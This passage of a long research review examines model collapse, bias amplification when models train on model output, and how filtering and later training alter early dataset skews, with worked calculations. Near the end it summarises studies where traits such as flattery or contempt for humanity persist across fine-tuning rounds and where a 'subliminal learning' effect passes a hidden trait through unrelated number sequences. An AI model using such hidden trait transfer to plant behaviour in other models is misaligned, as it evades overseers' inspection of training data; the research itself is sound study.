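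These are correlations over 33 months, and anything else that changed steadily in that period could have produced them. AI pages may also resemble one another because people use chatbots for similar jobs, such as marketing. The negative results are weak too. With 33 data points, a correlation must exceed about 0.34 to be statistically significant, and the style correlation was 0.24. The style test compared three-letter sequences, which would miss many habits that readers notice.

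Bestvater and colleagues found that, on pages published after ChatGPT's release, em dashes were about twice as frequent in early 2026 as in early 2023, and words typical of AI, such as "delve" and "tapestry", had more than doubled. But two-thirds of the rise in those words happened between the first and second halves of 2023. The sample for the first half must have been small, because it could include only pages published in the previous few months.

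### What detectors get wrong

Both studies used detectors from the same company, so they do not confirm each other independently. Open Pangram also flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT's release, most of them presumably by mistake. An error of that size hardly affects the 10% figure. But the rate of AI text detected on .edu and .gov pages in 2026 was also about 1%, so nearly all of those detections could be errors. The rate on .com pages was about 9%.

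The methodology of Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* reports that Open Pangram and Pangram's commercial detector agreed on 96% of 62,370 pages. High agreement is expected because most pages are human-written and easy to classify. Corrected for chance, agreement was 0.61, where 1 is perfect. If both detectors flagged the same share of pages, these figures imply that each confirmed only about five in eight of the other's flags. Estimates of the overall share of AI-written pages can still be roughly right if the number of human-written pages wrongly flagged is close to the number of AI-written pages missed.

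Dolezal and colleagues tested four detectors before choosing Pangram's, which made no mistakes on texts longer than 50 words. They used only 20 AI texts and 20 human texts at each length, so they could have missed an error rate of several per cent. The tests covered different languages and model families but not dialects, and the Pew study reports no error rates for dialects. A developer who used a detector to keep AI text out of a corpus would add another filter with an unknown effect on African American Language (AAL).

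### How rare text disappears

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when each model is trained on the previous model's output. The work first circulated in 2023 and made the term "model collapse" widely known. In early collapse, a model loses information about the rare parts of the original data. In late collapse, its output barely resembles that data and usually varies much less.

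The early form can happen by chance alone. Suppose a corpus has 100 texts, two of them in dialect B. A model learns these proportions perfectly and writes 100 new texts, which become the entire corpus for the next model. Each new text has a 98% chance of being in some other dialect, so the probability that none is in B is

0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13

or 13%. If that happens, the next model never sees B and cannot write it, and neither can any model after that. If B survives, it faces the same risk again in the next round, starting from whatever share it then has. The probability that it has disappeared is about 28% after two rounds, just over half after five and about 70% after ten.

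Chance can also increase B's share, and the average over many runs stays at 2%. But once a share reaches zero, it stays there. Shumailov and colleagues prove that this process always ends with one kind of text, and that each kind's chance of being the one left equals its original share. B would therefore fill the whole corpus in 2% of runs and vanish in the other 98%.

A larger sample gives strong protection against leaving a group out. The table shows the probability that a group is missing from a single random sample. Its last row uses the share of FineWeb-Edu documents that Deas and colleagues' dialect model labelled as AAL.

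| Group's share | 100 texts | 1,000 texts | 100,000 texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 13% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | almost 0 |
| 0.0009% | 99.9% | 99% | 41% |

Because corpora contain billions of documents, a dialect is unlikely to disappear from one by chance, but it could easily be missing from a set of a few thousand example answers.

The way programs pick words is a greater threat, because it can remove rare text from a corpus of any size. Many programs use a setting called temperature, T, which raises each option's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. At a temperature of 1, the model writes with the probabilities it learned. At 0.8, an option with a 2% probability falls to about 0.8%. If the next model learns that share and generates text at the same temperature, the option falls to 0.2%, and to 0.05% with the model after that. This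 simplified example treats a whole text as a single choice, but the share also falls when a model picks one token at a time.

Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. They had it continue every passage, trained the next generation on the continuations, and repeated this. Later generations wrote more text to which the original model assigned a high probability, along with some it would never have produced. Given a prompt about medieval church towers, the first model wrote about architecture, while the ninth generation after it listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

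The damage was more limited than that example suggests. The models got only slightly worse when a random 10% of the original text was kept in every round. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out in their paper *Position* that even when none was kept, perplexity levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's.

Shumailov and colleagues warn that rare events are often relevant to marginalised groups. Their experiment did not track any group, so the warning is an inference from the general loss of rare text.

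### Replacing the data or adding to it

The proof that only one kind of text survives assumes that each generation's output replaces all earlier data. (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues' 2025 *Author Correction* fixed a symbol in the sentence stating this assumption.) Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, asked what happens if the new text is added to the old text instead. In the dialect example, the two original texts in dialect B would then stay in the corpus. If none of the first 100 synthetic texts were in B, its share would fall to 1%, but the next model could still learn it.

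They worked out the effect on average error for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship between inputs and a number. If the true slope is w, the first model, trained on noisy human data, estimates it as w + e₁, where e₁ is its error. The model's predictions, plus fresh noise, then become the new labels for the same inputs. A model fitted only to those labels estimates the slope as w + e₁ + e₂, where e₂ is a new, independent error caused by the fresh noise.

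If the new labels replace the old ones, the second model gets w + e₁ + e₂. After n rounds, the total error is e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ. The errors are independent and equally large on average, so the expected squared error is n times the first model's.

If the new labels join the old ones, the data in round n consist of n blocks of equal size. The older blocks together give the previous model's slope. The newest block gives that slope plus eₙ, but it is only one block in n, so it moves the overall result by eₙ/n. The total error is

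e₁ + e₂/2 + e₃/3 + … + eₙ/n

and the expected squared error, as a multiple of the first model's, is

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

This sum stays below π²/6, or about 1.64, however many rounds there are. The table also includes an intermediate case, which Dohmatob and two colleagues pointed out to the researchers. In this case, each model is trained only on its predecessor's output, but round n uses n times as much output as the first round.

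| Round | Replace | Replace with ever larger sets | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.3 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

In the intermediate case, error grows slowly but without limit. More synthetic data therefore helps, but it does not substitute for keeping the original.

Accumulating synthetic data can make a model worse even when its error stays bounded. In round 10, ten blocks of human data would have reduced the error to about a tenth of the first model's, but the accumulated data leave an error about 15 times that size. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) also notes that accumulating synthetic data gives a worse final model than training on real data alone.

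Gerstgrasser and colleagues found a similar pattern in language models with 9 to 125 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories. Test error rose over the generations when new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when new stories were added to the old ones. Error also rose, though more slowly, when a larger set of new stories replaced the old ones, so the amount of text alone does not explain the difference. Replacement raised error more at lower sampling temperatures. OpenAI models wrote the original "real" stories, so these probably had fewer rare features to lose than human writing does.

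A test with image models gives more reason to worry about rare groups. When generated faces were added to the earlier training images instead of replacing them, average error rose far more slowly. The models still produced the main kinds of variation, such as gender, but they seemed to stop producing glasses and accessories.

### A lasting error from a small share

*A Tale of Tails* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) examined how synthetic text changes the rate at which models improve with more data. According to a summary by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, enough real data can make up for synthetic text that lacks the rare parts of real text, but no amount of synthetic text alone can restore the original rate of improvement.

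Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, went further, showing that even 1% synthetic data can eventually stop a model from improving. In the simplest version of their regression model, the error is about

σ²d/n + p²c²

where σ² is the noise in the data, d the number of inputs, n the number of examples, p the synthetic share, and c² the mismatch between synthetic and real data. Collecting more examples reduces only the first term. The second is a floor, which remains unless p or c² shrinks.

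The size of the floor also matters. If σ² and c² are both 1, a synthetic share of 1% creates a floor of 0.0001, and the model needs 10,000 examples per input before the ordinary error falls to that level. With a share of 40%, the floor is 0.16, and the ordinary error reaches it after about six examples per input. "Collapse" here means that the model stops improving, which is much milder than producing nonsense.

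Dohmatob and colleagues also use "synthetic" for any training data that differ systematically from the test data. This can include human writing, so a corpus of Reddit posts would leave a floor of this kind if the model were tested on court transcripts. The result therefore applies to unrepresentative data in general, and it assumes that the mismatch stays the same as the corpus grows. The mismatch can shrink if developers choose or correct synthetic text to bring it closer to what they want the model to do. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) builds on this work and considers how synthetic data can help as well as harm.

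Dohmatob and colleagues ran a small supporting test on language models, training versions of GPT-2 on children's stories written by another model. Moderate amounts of synthetic text slowed the models' improvement. The researchers expected improvement to stop eventually, but the test did not show this.

### Which assumptions match current practice

Researchers sometimes disagree about model collapse because they mean different things by it. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers. One team saw an image model's error double and then level off, and called this collapse because the error had risen. Gerstgrasser and colleagues read the same graph as evidence against collapse because the error had stopped rising.

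Developers keep old web text when they train new models, and in 2025 Nvidia was still reusing pages from 2013. The most alarming results instead assume replacement, where new data takes the place of old. Schaeffer and colleagues make this argument forcefully, though two of the four also co-wrote the paper in favour of accumulation. Simple accumulation is not quite accurate either, because developers select a limited amount of text from a growing supply. Experiments suggest that test error stabilises in that case too, but Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no proof.

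Developers can also keep adding human text, which the basic accumulation proof leaves out. In tests on GPT-2, *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) found that models improved when every round included 1,000 fresh human documents, even though the human share fell as the number of synthetic documents grew. Researchers have not settled how much human text is enough. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) calculates that more is needed than earlier work implied.

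Most of the theory also describes a single chain, in which each model is trained on the previous model's output. *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* objects that thousands of models share corpora and add their output to them. Through the Nemotron collection, for example, one model's rephrasing spread to several others at once. Mixing output from different models may preserve some variety, but not if most of the output comes from one model widely used for rephrasing.

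The proofs also mostly treat synthetic text as a raw sample of a model's output. In practice, developers often base synthetic text on human documents and then filter it, which probably preserves more facts than having a model write from scratch. Kang and colleagues found no loss of performance from rephrased pages, but mixtures containing invented textbooks showed some of the patterns that theories of model collapse predict. They studied only one round of training. *Language Generation with Replay* (Racca, Valko and Sanyal, 2026) lists data cleaning, watermarking and, in some cases, "blissful ignorance" among developers' responses to synthetic text that enters training data through web crawls. It also shows theoretically that the usual safeguards can fail.

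Schaeffer and colleagues expect average error to stay under control but some rare text to disappear, often harming subgroups most. They calculate that developers could train trillions of models before chance alone reduced all text to a single kind. The calculation leaves out sampling temperature and rephrasing, which can remove rare writing much sooner. Losing rare writing would barely change average error. If a model started with the same error on all text, and its error then doubled on a dialect that made up 2% of the test set, its average error would rise by only 2%.

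## Whether training on model output amplifies group bias (from 2024)

When models train on model output, chance can eliminate a small group's writing, but it doesn't change the group's average share across many runs. Likewise, a model that reproduces a stereotype by writing "she" after "nurse" exactly as often as its training text did will pass on the same percentage, give or take some random variation. A skew grows round after round only if something favours the more common option each time.

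*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) illustrates this with photographs of women who work in healthcare. In the training data, two-thirds are labeled nurses and one-third doctors, and nothing in the pictures shows which is which. A tagging program that picks labels at random in those proportions keeps the nurses at two-thirds, but one that always picks the most likely label labels every woman a nurse. If users post the photographs online with those tags, the next program is trained on a collection in which an even larger share of the women are labeled nurses.

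The best-guess program is also more accurate. It is correct for about 67% of the women, while the random program is correct for about 56%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would therefore choose the program that makes the skew worse.

### How a lower temperature compounds

Most text generators fall between these two extremes. With two options, sampling at a temperature of 0.8 multiplies the log-odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), by 1.25. Sampling each later model at the same temperature multiplies them by 1.25 again.

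| Share in the human text | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 5 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 56% | 58% | 65% | 87% |
| 70% | 74% | 79% | 93% | over 99.9% |
| 84% | 89% | 93% | 99% | over 99.9% |

The last row is the nurse example. Every split except an even one moves towards the majority. A temperature above 1 moves splits towards even instead. At 1.25, a 70% association would fall to 57% in five rounds, though the text would also become less coherent.

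The table shows the direction of the change better than its speed, because a real stereotype is spread over many word choices, and the preceding text determines some of them. Experiments support the direction. When Taori and Hashimoto repeatedly trained language models on text that included earlier models' output, toxicity and repetition grew. Both grew much less when the models sampled words at random than when they used beam search, which looks for the most probable passage.

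### Users who keep their favourites

People can also influence what later models learn by choosing which output to keep. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Midjourney, an image generator that offers four pictures for each request. Users enlarge the one they like best, and a dataset called JourneyDB contains only enlarged pictures. A model trained on that dataset learns the users' tastes without a reward model.

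Ferbach and colleagues assume that users choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, extended to more than two options. If users could choose from a very large number of pictures, each round would multiply a picture's probability by exp(r), where r is its reward, and then rescale. After t rounds, the result is the same as preference training with β = 1/t. If users preferred one kind of picture to another 60% of the time, ten rounds would raise the preferred kind from 50% of the pictures to 98%. The change is slower when users have fewer pictures to choose from. With only two, ten rounds would raise the share from 50% to 89%.

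The researchers tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten equally common classes. In each round, their model generated 50,000 images, and simulated users picked 2,500 of them for the next round of training. When the users favoured images that a classifier labelled as aeroplanes, the model came to generate mostly aeroplanes.

In a second test, the users favoured any picture the classifier was confident about, whatever its class. The classifier was more confident about some classes than others, so the shares of the ten classes drifted further apart with each round. A developer who keeps only the synthetic text that a quality classifier scores highly could cause the shares of different dialects to drift apart in a similar way, without preferring any dialect.

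The simulated users' tastes never changed. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) instead models people whose tastes shift as they get used to the output, and identifies this shift as a risk in addition to the loss of variety.

### Image models that lost a group

In *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) tracked demographic groups through a chain of image models. Each generator learned from the previous generator's pictures, and each classifier from the previous classifier's labels. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces labelled by gender and attractiveness, the smaller gender group fell to 0% of the generated faces within ten generations. A program assigned the genders from increasingly degraded faces, so the true share may not have been exactly zero.

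By contrast, generators trained on FairFace, which has a balanced mix of races and genders, continued to produce a balanced mix even as the pictures deteriorated. In a test with coloured handwritten digits, the pictures gradually came to resemble an 8, which looks like all the digits laid on top of one another. The researchers had made high digits, including 8, the favourable class, so that class grew. A collapsing model can therefore favour a group for reasons that have little to do with prejudice, and Wyllie and colleagues found it hard to predict which group that would be.

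Developers could easily miss the damage. In tests with a chain of classifiers and a fixed generator, accuracy on two sets of digits fell by 10% to 15% over 40 generations, and the gaps in error rates between groups widened. But when the researchers scored each classifier against the previous classifier's labels, accuracy looked close to 100% and the gaps close to zero.

Their remedy, called STAR, sets quotas for each batch of training images. It draws about a quarter more images than the batch needs, sorts them by group and label, and tries to fill every category equally. It fills any remaining places with random leftovers. This usually reduced the gaps between groups, and applying it to the generators preserved the groups better than applying it to the classifiers.

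A quota can't be met if the generator produces too few usable examples of a group. In the FairFace test, this was true of most races in the first generator's output, so large gaps remained. Rare pictures may also go through the chain more often than others, and the models can mislabel or distort them each time.

### Political slant in GPT-2

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification*, tested whether political slant grows in language models trained on model output. They trained GPT-2 on 1,518 US news articles, split equally among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. They then had the model write a new version of every article, trained the next model on those versions, and continued this way for ten rounds. A classifier trained on other articles from the same collection labelled each article's political leaning.

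Before any of this training, the classifier rated 46.8% of GPT-2's articles as right-leaning, 47.9% as centrist and about 5% as left-leaning. Training on the balanced human articles raised the right-leaning share to 53.7%. That share rose to 67.6% in the sixth round of training on model output, then levelled off.

The researchers contributed to this drift by turning off random word choice, which they did to make the results reproducible. This made GPT-2 behave much like the best-guess tagging program. A model that sampled its words would probably have drifted more slowly.

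The measurements are also doubtful in the later rounds, because the classifier was trained on real journalism and most of the articles were incoherent by the tenth round. Even the first version of one article about Donald Trump's immigration policy kept repeating the same sentences. The researchers read that version as leaning right, but the classifier gave a 99.6% probability that it was centrist.

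Wang and colleagues argue that slant and loss of quality have separate causes, because they were linked to different neurons. Of 9,216 neurons, 3,243 had weights that changed with the slant and 1,033 had weights that changed with text quality, with 389 in both groups. But two unrelated groups of those sizes would share about 363 neurons by chance. The two sets therefore seem roughly independent, which is weaker than showing that the two are separate within the model. The sharpening calculation gives a better reason to separate the two problems, because it makes a skew grow without any sampling error. Simulations in the published version of *Bias Amplification* show the same thing.

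### Gender gaps in generated biographies

The most direct test of group bias in a language model came in August 2026, in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin). The researchers trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model from Alibaba, on 27,752 short biographies written by people. The biographies were divided equally among 28 professions, but most professions had more of one gender than the other. The model then wrote a new set of biographies, which became the training text for the next round. The researchers repeated this for five rounds.

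They generated the text in two ways. In seeded generation, the model received the first 30 tokens of a human biography and wrote the rest. In few-shot generation, it received three human biographies as examples and wrote a new one. They also compared what the paper calls recursive training, in which each round continued with the model from the previous round, with restarting from the same model every time.

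After each round, the model read about 19,600 human-written biographies it had not been trained on and chose between the person's real profession and a similar one, for example nurse or physician. For each of the 28 professions, the researchers subtracted the percentage of women the model classified correctly from the percentage of men. They combined the differences by squaring them, averaging the squares and taking the square root. The table gives the result in percentage points. The human-only model kept training on the original biographies, and its results end one round earlier.

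| Rounds after the first human training | Human text only | Continued, seeded | Continued, few-shot | Restarted, seeded | Restarted, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 |
| 1 | 12.6 | 15.8 | 16.4 | 17.5 | 16.4 |
| 2 | 11.3 | 15.4 | 18.8 | 17.4 | 16.4 |
| 3 | 12.4 | 15.9 | 15.6 | 14.2 | 18.2 |
| 4 | 12.6 | 20.4 | 13.9 | 18.3 | 19.7 |
| 5 | not reported | 19.4 | 13.5 | 17.9 | 18.9 |

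Every figure from training on synthetic biographies is higher than every figure from training on human text alone. This is good evidence that the synthetic text widened the gap, since repeated training on the same narrow subject did not widen it by itself.

The evidence that bias keeps growing with each round of training is weaker. Much of the increase came in the first synthetic round, and the gap in the restarted seeded runs then rose and fell without a clear trend. The researchers generated text at a temperature of 0.9, at which the sharpening formula would raise a 70% association to 81% in five rounds. Such steady growth is hard to see in the table, though seeding may have limited it by fixing the start of every biography.

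Attorneys, nurses and pastors accounted for most of the gap, contributing 57% of the sum of squares in the last continued seeded round. The model recognised male attorneys 49 percentage points more often than female ones, up from 20.5 points before the synthetic rounds. The only other answer was "paralegal", so the model gave many female attorneys a lower-ranking job. It also recognised female nurses 43 points more often than male ones, where the other answer was "physician".

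The differences for other professions changed erratically. For fashion models, the difference went from 21 points in favour of women to 24 points in favour of men in a single round. The paper gives no margins of error for these figures, so it is unclear how much the overall gap would vary if the researchers repeated the experiment.

### Did bias rise before quality fell?

Proskurina and colleagues call their result "fairness collapse" and argue that bias grows before the usual signs of declining quality appear. As partial evidence, they cite perplexity, which improved from 16.1 to 10.6 in the continued seeded runs while the gender gap widened. But they measured perplexity on each round's own training text, and model-written text is usually easier to predict, so the score can improve while the model gets worse at predicting human writing. Wang and colleagues saw perplexity fall while GPT-2's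 articles turned into gibberish. Measuring perplexity on the held-out human biographies would have been more informative.

In the continued runs, accuracy on MMLU, the broad set of exam questions, fell from 42% to 32% with seeded generation and to 25% with few-shot generation. Guessing would score 25%, because each question has four options. With seeded generation, the gender gap grew most in the fourth round, when the model had already lost several points on MMLU.

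MMLU accuracy also fell in the human-only runs, to 34.6% after four extra rounds, compared with 33.8% in the continued seeded runs. Most of the decline in the seeded runs therefore probably came from training a small model only on biographies. The same is probably true of the change in another of the paper's measures, the difference in how well the model predicts men's and women's biographies. Over the same number of rounds, it went from −0.093 to −0.103 with human text and to −0.106 with seeded text.

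The restarted runs support the claim better. With seeded generation, the gender gap rose from 13.2 to 17.9 points while MMLU accuracy fell only from 42% to 39%. In the first round, the gap rose by more than four points and MMLU accuracy did not fall, so a developer who tracked only MMLU would have missed the change.

Two other tests of stereotyping gave conflicting results. In the continued seeded runs, SoFA, which compares the probabilities a model assigns to stereotypes about different identities, doubled from 0.51 to 1.02. CrowS-Pairs measures how often a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to a nearly identical alternative. That share was 57.8% at the start, rose to 61.3% after one round and ended at 55.6%. The paper reports neither test for the human-only runs, so repeated training could also explain part of the rise in SoFA.

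The few-shot gender gap fell from 18.8 back to 13.5 points, but this is probably not good news either, because the model was also choosing the right profession less often overall, 72% of the time compared with 80% at the start. The gap for attorneys shrank from 44 points to almost nothing, which could happen if the model mislabeled men and women equally often, for example by calling every attorney a paralegal.

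### Traits that persist without growing

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) found little amplification in a broader set of tests, reported in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. ("Idempotent" means that repeating an operation has no further effect.) They gave models one of seven traits, such as flattery, superstitious optimism or contempt for humanity, then trained each new model on its predecessor's output. Another model scored the strength of the trait from 1 to 100. They counted a trait as amplified if, in the fourth round or later, its score was at least 15 points higher than in the first model with the trait.

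When the models learned from generated documents, this happened in only 12 of 270 trials. When they learned from example answers, whether it happened depended on small details. Superstitious optimism grew when the researchers created the trait with 24 examples, but almost disappeared within six rounds when they used 26. With hundreds of examples in each round, the traits usually stayed about equally strong, in some tests for at least 20 rounds. When a trait grew, the text usually became less coherent, and one model ended up answering mostly in emojis.

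Results differed for preference training, in which the researchers used DPO to teach each model to prefer the latest model's answers over the original model's. When they kept training the same model, traits reliably grew, sometimes to an extreme. When they restarted from the original model each time, growth was rare and soon stopped. This fits the argument about what amplification requires, because the preference pairs rewarded the trait in every round.

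These results conflict with the gender findings less than they seem to, because none of the seven traits was a bias about a group and the 15-point threshold is designed to ignore small changes. The results do suggest that a bias is more likely to persist from one model to the next than to keep growing, unless the training keeps rewarding it.

### Traits hidden in unrelated text

Removing every biased sentence from synthetic text may not stop a bias from spreading. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described how a model can pick up a trait from another model's output even when the text never mentions it, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises the experiment. The researchers told one model, the teacher, that it was obsessed with cats, and had it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They then trained a second model, the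 student, on the numbers alone. When asked about its favourite animal, the student sometimes chose cats.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and also showed it in a Qwen model, and another team found it in one of Google's Gemma models. It did not appear when the teacher and student came from different base models, so it is unlikely to explain bias that spreads between companies, such as when Nvidia trains its own models on text from Qwen. It matters more when a developer fine-tunes a model on answers from another version of the same model.

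The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training only a small set of added parameters and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders cannot easily check whether this explains the GPT results. The example also concerns a fondness for cats, and a prejudice against a dialect might not transfer the same way.

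### What human text does to a growing skew

Keeping human text in the training data limits how far a skew can grow. In the sharpening example, suppose half of the training text in every round is human, with the original 70% association. The association then levels off at about 75% in the training text and about 80% in the model's output. If only a tenth of the text is human, it levels off at about 94% and 97%.

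Taori and Hashimoto proved a general limit of this kind. Let δ be the most by which a model's output can exceed the skew of its training text. If each round adds m human examples and k model-written ones to the existing data, the total increase is at most

δ × (m + k) ÷ m

At a temperature of 0.8, δ is about 5 percentage points for two options. If half the training text is human and half is synthetic, the limit is 10 points, almost exactly what the example reaches. If only a tenth is human, the limit is 50 points, which offers little protection.

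Ferbach and colleagues proved a similar limit for users who pick their favourites, but it applies only if the synthetic share is small enough. When users choose from four pictures, the synthetic share must be below a quarter. In their test with ten classes of photographs, the classes stayed roughly equal in size when two-thirds of the images in each round were real.

Wang and colleagues found that 41.9% of the output was right-leaning after ten rounds when they kept a random 10% of the human articles in each round, and 42.7% when they kept all the earlier data. Both figures are well below the peak of 67.6% and closer to the one-third of human articles that were right-leaning.

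The same remedy seemed to fail in a second test, which began with centrist articles only. Even with 10% of the originals in every round, the centrist share of the output rose from 72.9% to 88.2%. Because all the originals were centrist, keeping some of them would be expected to push the output towards 100% centrist. An early version of *Bias Amplification* said that keeping human data worked against growing bias, but later versions cite this test as evidence that it sometimes doesn't. Human text moves a model's output towards the balance in that text. Mixing in more ordinary web pages might bring the nurse example back to 84% "she", but not to 50%.

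Proskurina and colleagues began each seeded biography with 30 human tokens, which made these biographies about 48% human text on average, and the gender gap still grew. They did not test mixtures of whole human and synthetic biographies. Complete human biographies may do more to correct a stereotype than these openings, which often give the person's pronoun and qualifications but leave the rest for the model to write.

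A model can also change the human text used in later training. If a chatbot serves some people badly, they may stop using it and contribute less to the next round. *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop* studies this in language models with simulated feedback, because researchers cannot get the companies' data on real users. Wyllie and colleagues simulated it with images by including fewer examples, in the real half of the training data, from groups that the classifier treated badly. The real images still slowed the overall decline, but they now carried some of the classifier's bias. In a test with coloured digits, quotas reversed this effect when applied to the classifier but not when applied to the generator.

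## What later training does to an early skew (2022–2026)

The loop experiments tracked a skew from one model to its successors. A skew can also change within a single model's development, from crawled pages through filtering, pretraining and post-training to the chatbot's answers. It compounds if a later stage increases the skew left by an earlier one, but later training can also shrink or remove it.

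### Several filters in a row

Percentage shares are awkward for following a group through many stages, because the same filter takes more percentage points from a large group than from a small one. Odds are simpler. A group with 5% of the documents has odds of 5 to 95, or about 0.053, and each filter multiplies those odds by

share of the group's documents it keeps ÷ share of all other documents it keeps

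The toxicity filter in the earlier example kept 85% of the harmless documents in dialect B and 95% of the rest, a ratio of 0.895. If four such filters make their mistakes independently, they reduce the odds from 0.053 to 0.053 × 0.895⁴, or 0.034, which is a share of 3.3%. The table compares the independent case with two extremes.

| Harmless documents that the four filters remove | Lost in B | Lost elsewhere | B's final share |
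|---|---|---|---|
| The same ones each time | 15% | 5% | 4.5% |
| Independent of each other | 48% | 19% | 3.3% |
| Never the same ones | 60% | 20% | 2.6% |

A word list and a toxicity classifier both react to swearing, so they often remove the same pages. A guardrail may block similar text again once the chatbot is in use. Quality classifiers make different mistakes. The two that Stranisci and Hardmeier tested were more likely than average to keep a sentence that a list or toxicity classifier had flagged. With equal error rates, a word list and a quality classifier together would therefore remove more of B's documents than two similar word lists.

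### Multiplying a skew or replacing it

The same arithmetic can describe training. Taking the natural logarithm of the odds turns multiplication into addition, and two numbers then summarise what a later stage does:

new log-odds = a × old log-odds + b

The number b is the push that the stage adds, and a is the proportion of the old skew that it passes on.

| Later stage | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| Filter that keeps 85% of B and 95% of the rest | 1 | −0.11 |
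| Preference training, with 60% of raters against B and β = 0.5 | 1 | −0.81 |
| Sampling at a temperature of 0.8 | 1.25 | 0 |
| Training that erases the old habit | 0 | depends on the new data |

Suppose dialect B starts with a 5% share. Four independent filters reduce it to 3.3%, this preference training reduces it to 1.5%, and sampling at this temperature reduces it to 0.5%. Without the filters, the final share would be 0.9%, so the filters nearly halve it, although most of the loss happens later. If post-training erased the base model's habits, the final share would be the same with or without the filters.

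The example treats a whole answer as one choice and assumes that a base model writes in a dialect exactly as often as that dialect appears in its training text. It shows that researchers must change an early stage, repeat the later stages unchanged, and measure how much of the change remains at the end.

### Classifiers with two sources of bias

Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) ran such a test in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, using RoBERTa, a model that learns by filling in missing words. Developers usually fine-tune a model like this, or train it further on a smaller set of examples for one job. One of the study's two jobs was to name the occupation of each person in more than 400,000 online biographies with the pronouns removed. The other was to say which of nearly 130,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages were toxic.

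Before fine-tuning, the researchers altered the model's biases in several ways. They added random noise to its representations of words, or subtracted the direction associated with gender. In the most drastic version, they replaced all its learned weights with random numbers, which erased the effects of pretraining.

Little of this affected the finished classifiers. The ordinary classifier was 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon whose biography used "he" as one whose biography used "she", and this ratio stayed about the same however strongly the researchers debiased the model. Even with no pretraining, the gender gaps across 28 occupations correlated at 0.93 with the usual gaps. The correlation alone doesn't show that the gaps stayed the same size, since it would be 1 even if every gap shrank by half, but the surgeon ratio suggests that the sizes were stable too.

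The results for toxicity classifiers were less clear-cut. Without pretraining, the correlation with the usual pattern was 0.64, and the typical bias against an identity term fell modestly, but the largest biases, such as the one against "gay", did not. The classifier without pretraining was right on only 67% of comments, compared with 94% for the pretrained one, so it is a poor proxy for a fairer version of the same product.

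Steed and colleagues then estimated how much the fine-tuning data and the base model each contributed to the classifier's bias. When the share of "she" biographies in an occupation was 10% higher in the fine-tuning data, the classifier's relative success with women in that occupation was 6.5% higher. Reducing the base model's own bias by as much as debiasing had for nurses was associated with a change of only 0.5% in that relative success.

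The researchers also tried correcting the fine-tuning data, but this failed too, so developers still need to worry about pretraining. When the researchers balanced the pronouns within each occupation, the pattern of gaps hardly changed. When they deleted every comment that mentioned an identity term, the pretrained classifier kept nearly the same biases and labelled the single word "gay" as toxic. The old pattern disappeared only in a model that had no pretraining and saw no identity terms in fine-tuning.

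The two results are consistent if either source alone is enough to produce the bias. The web and the labelled comments contain the same prejudice, so removing it from one still leaves it in the other. An experiment that changes one stage at a time can therefore make both stages look unimportant. In the formula, *a* is small when the later data include information about a group and much larger when they don't.

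*On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) reports a more hopeful result from a different intervention. The researchers fine-tuned a model on one task with an added penalty for bias, then discarded the part that made the final decisions and fine-tuned the rest on another task without the penalty. Some of the reduction in bias carried over. This conflicts less than it seems to with the findings of Steed and colleagues, whose debiasing only adjusted representations of words, while the penalty changed how the model handled whole sentences in a similar task. Steed and colleagues read the earlier result as support for their view that fine-tuning can partly overwrite a model's biases.

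Both papers concern classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of labels. Steed and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other kinds of task or to bias against a dialect.

### Partisan text and hate-speech detection

A year later, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, changed the pretraining text instead of the model's internal numbers. They trained RoBERTa and GPT-2 further on six collections of text, with left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning collections from both news sites and Reddit. They first removed hateful posts with a classifier, so that any harm would come from ordinary political writing.

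The researchers measured each model's politics with the political compass test, a questionnaire of 62 statements that gives a social score and an economic score between −10 and 10. Training on left-leaning Reddit posts moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97, on the conservative side, to −3.03. Most other shifts were much smaller. News text changed RoBERTa's social score by an average of 0.64 points. In this test, training for longer on more partisan text did not push the model to the extremes.

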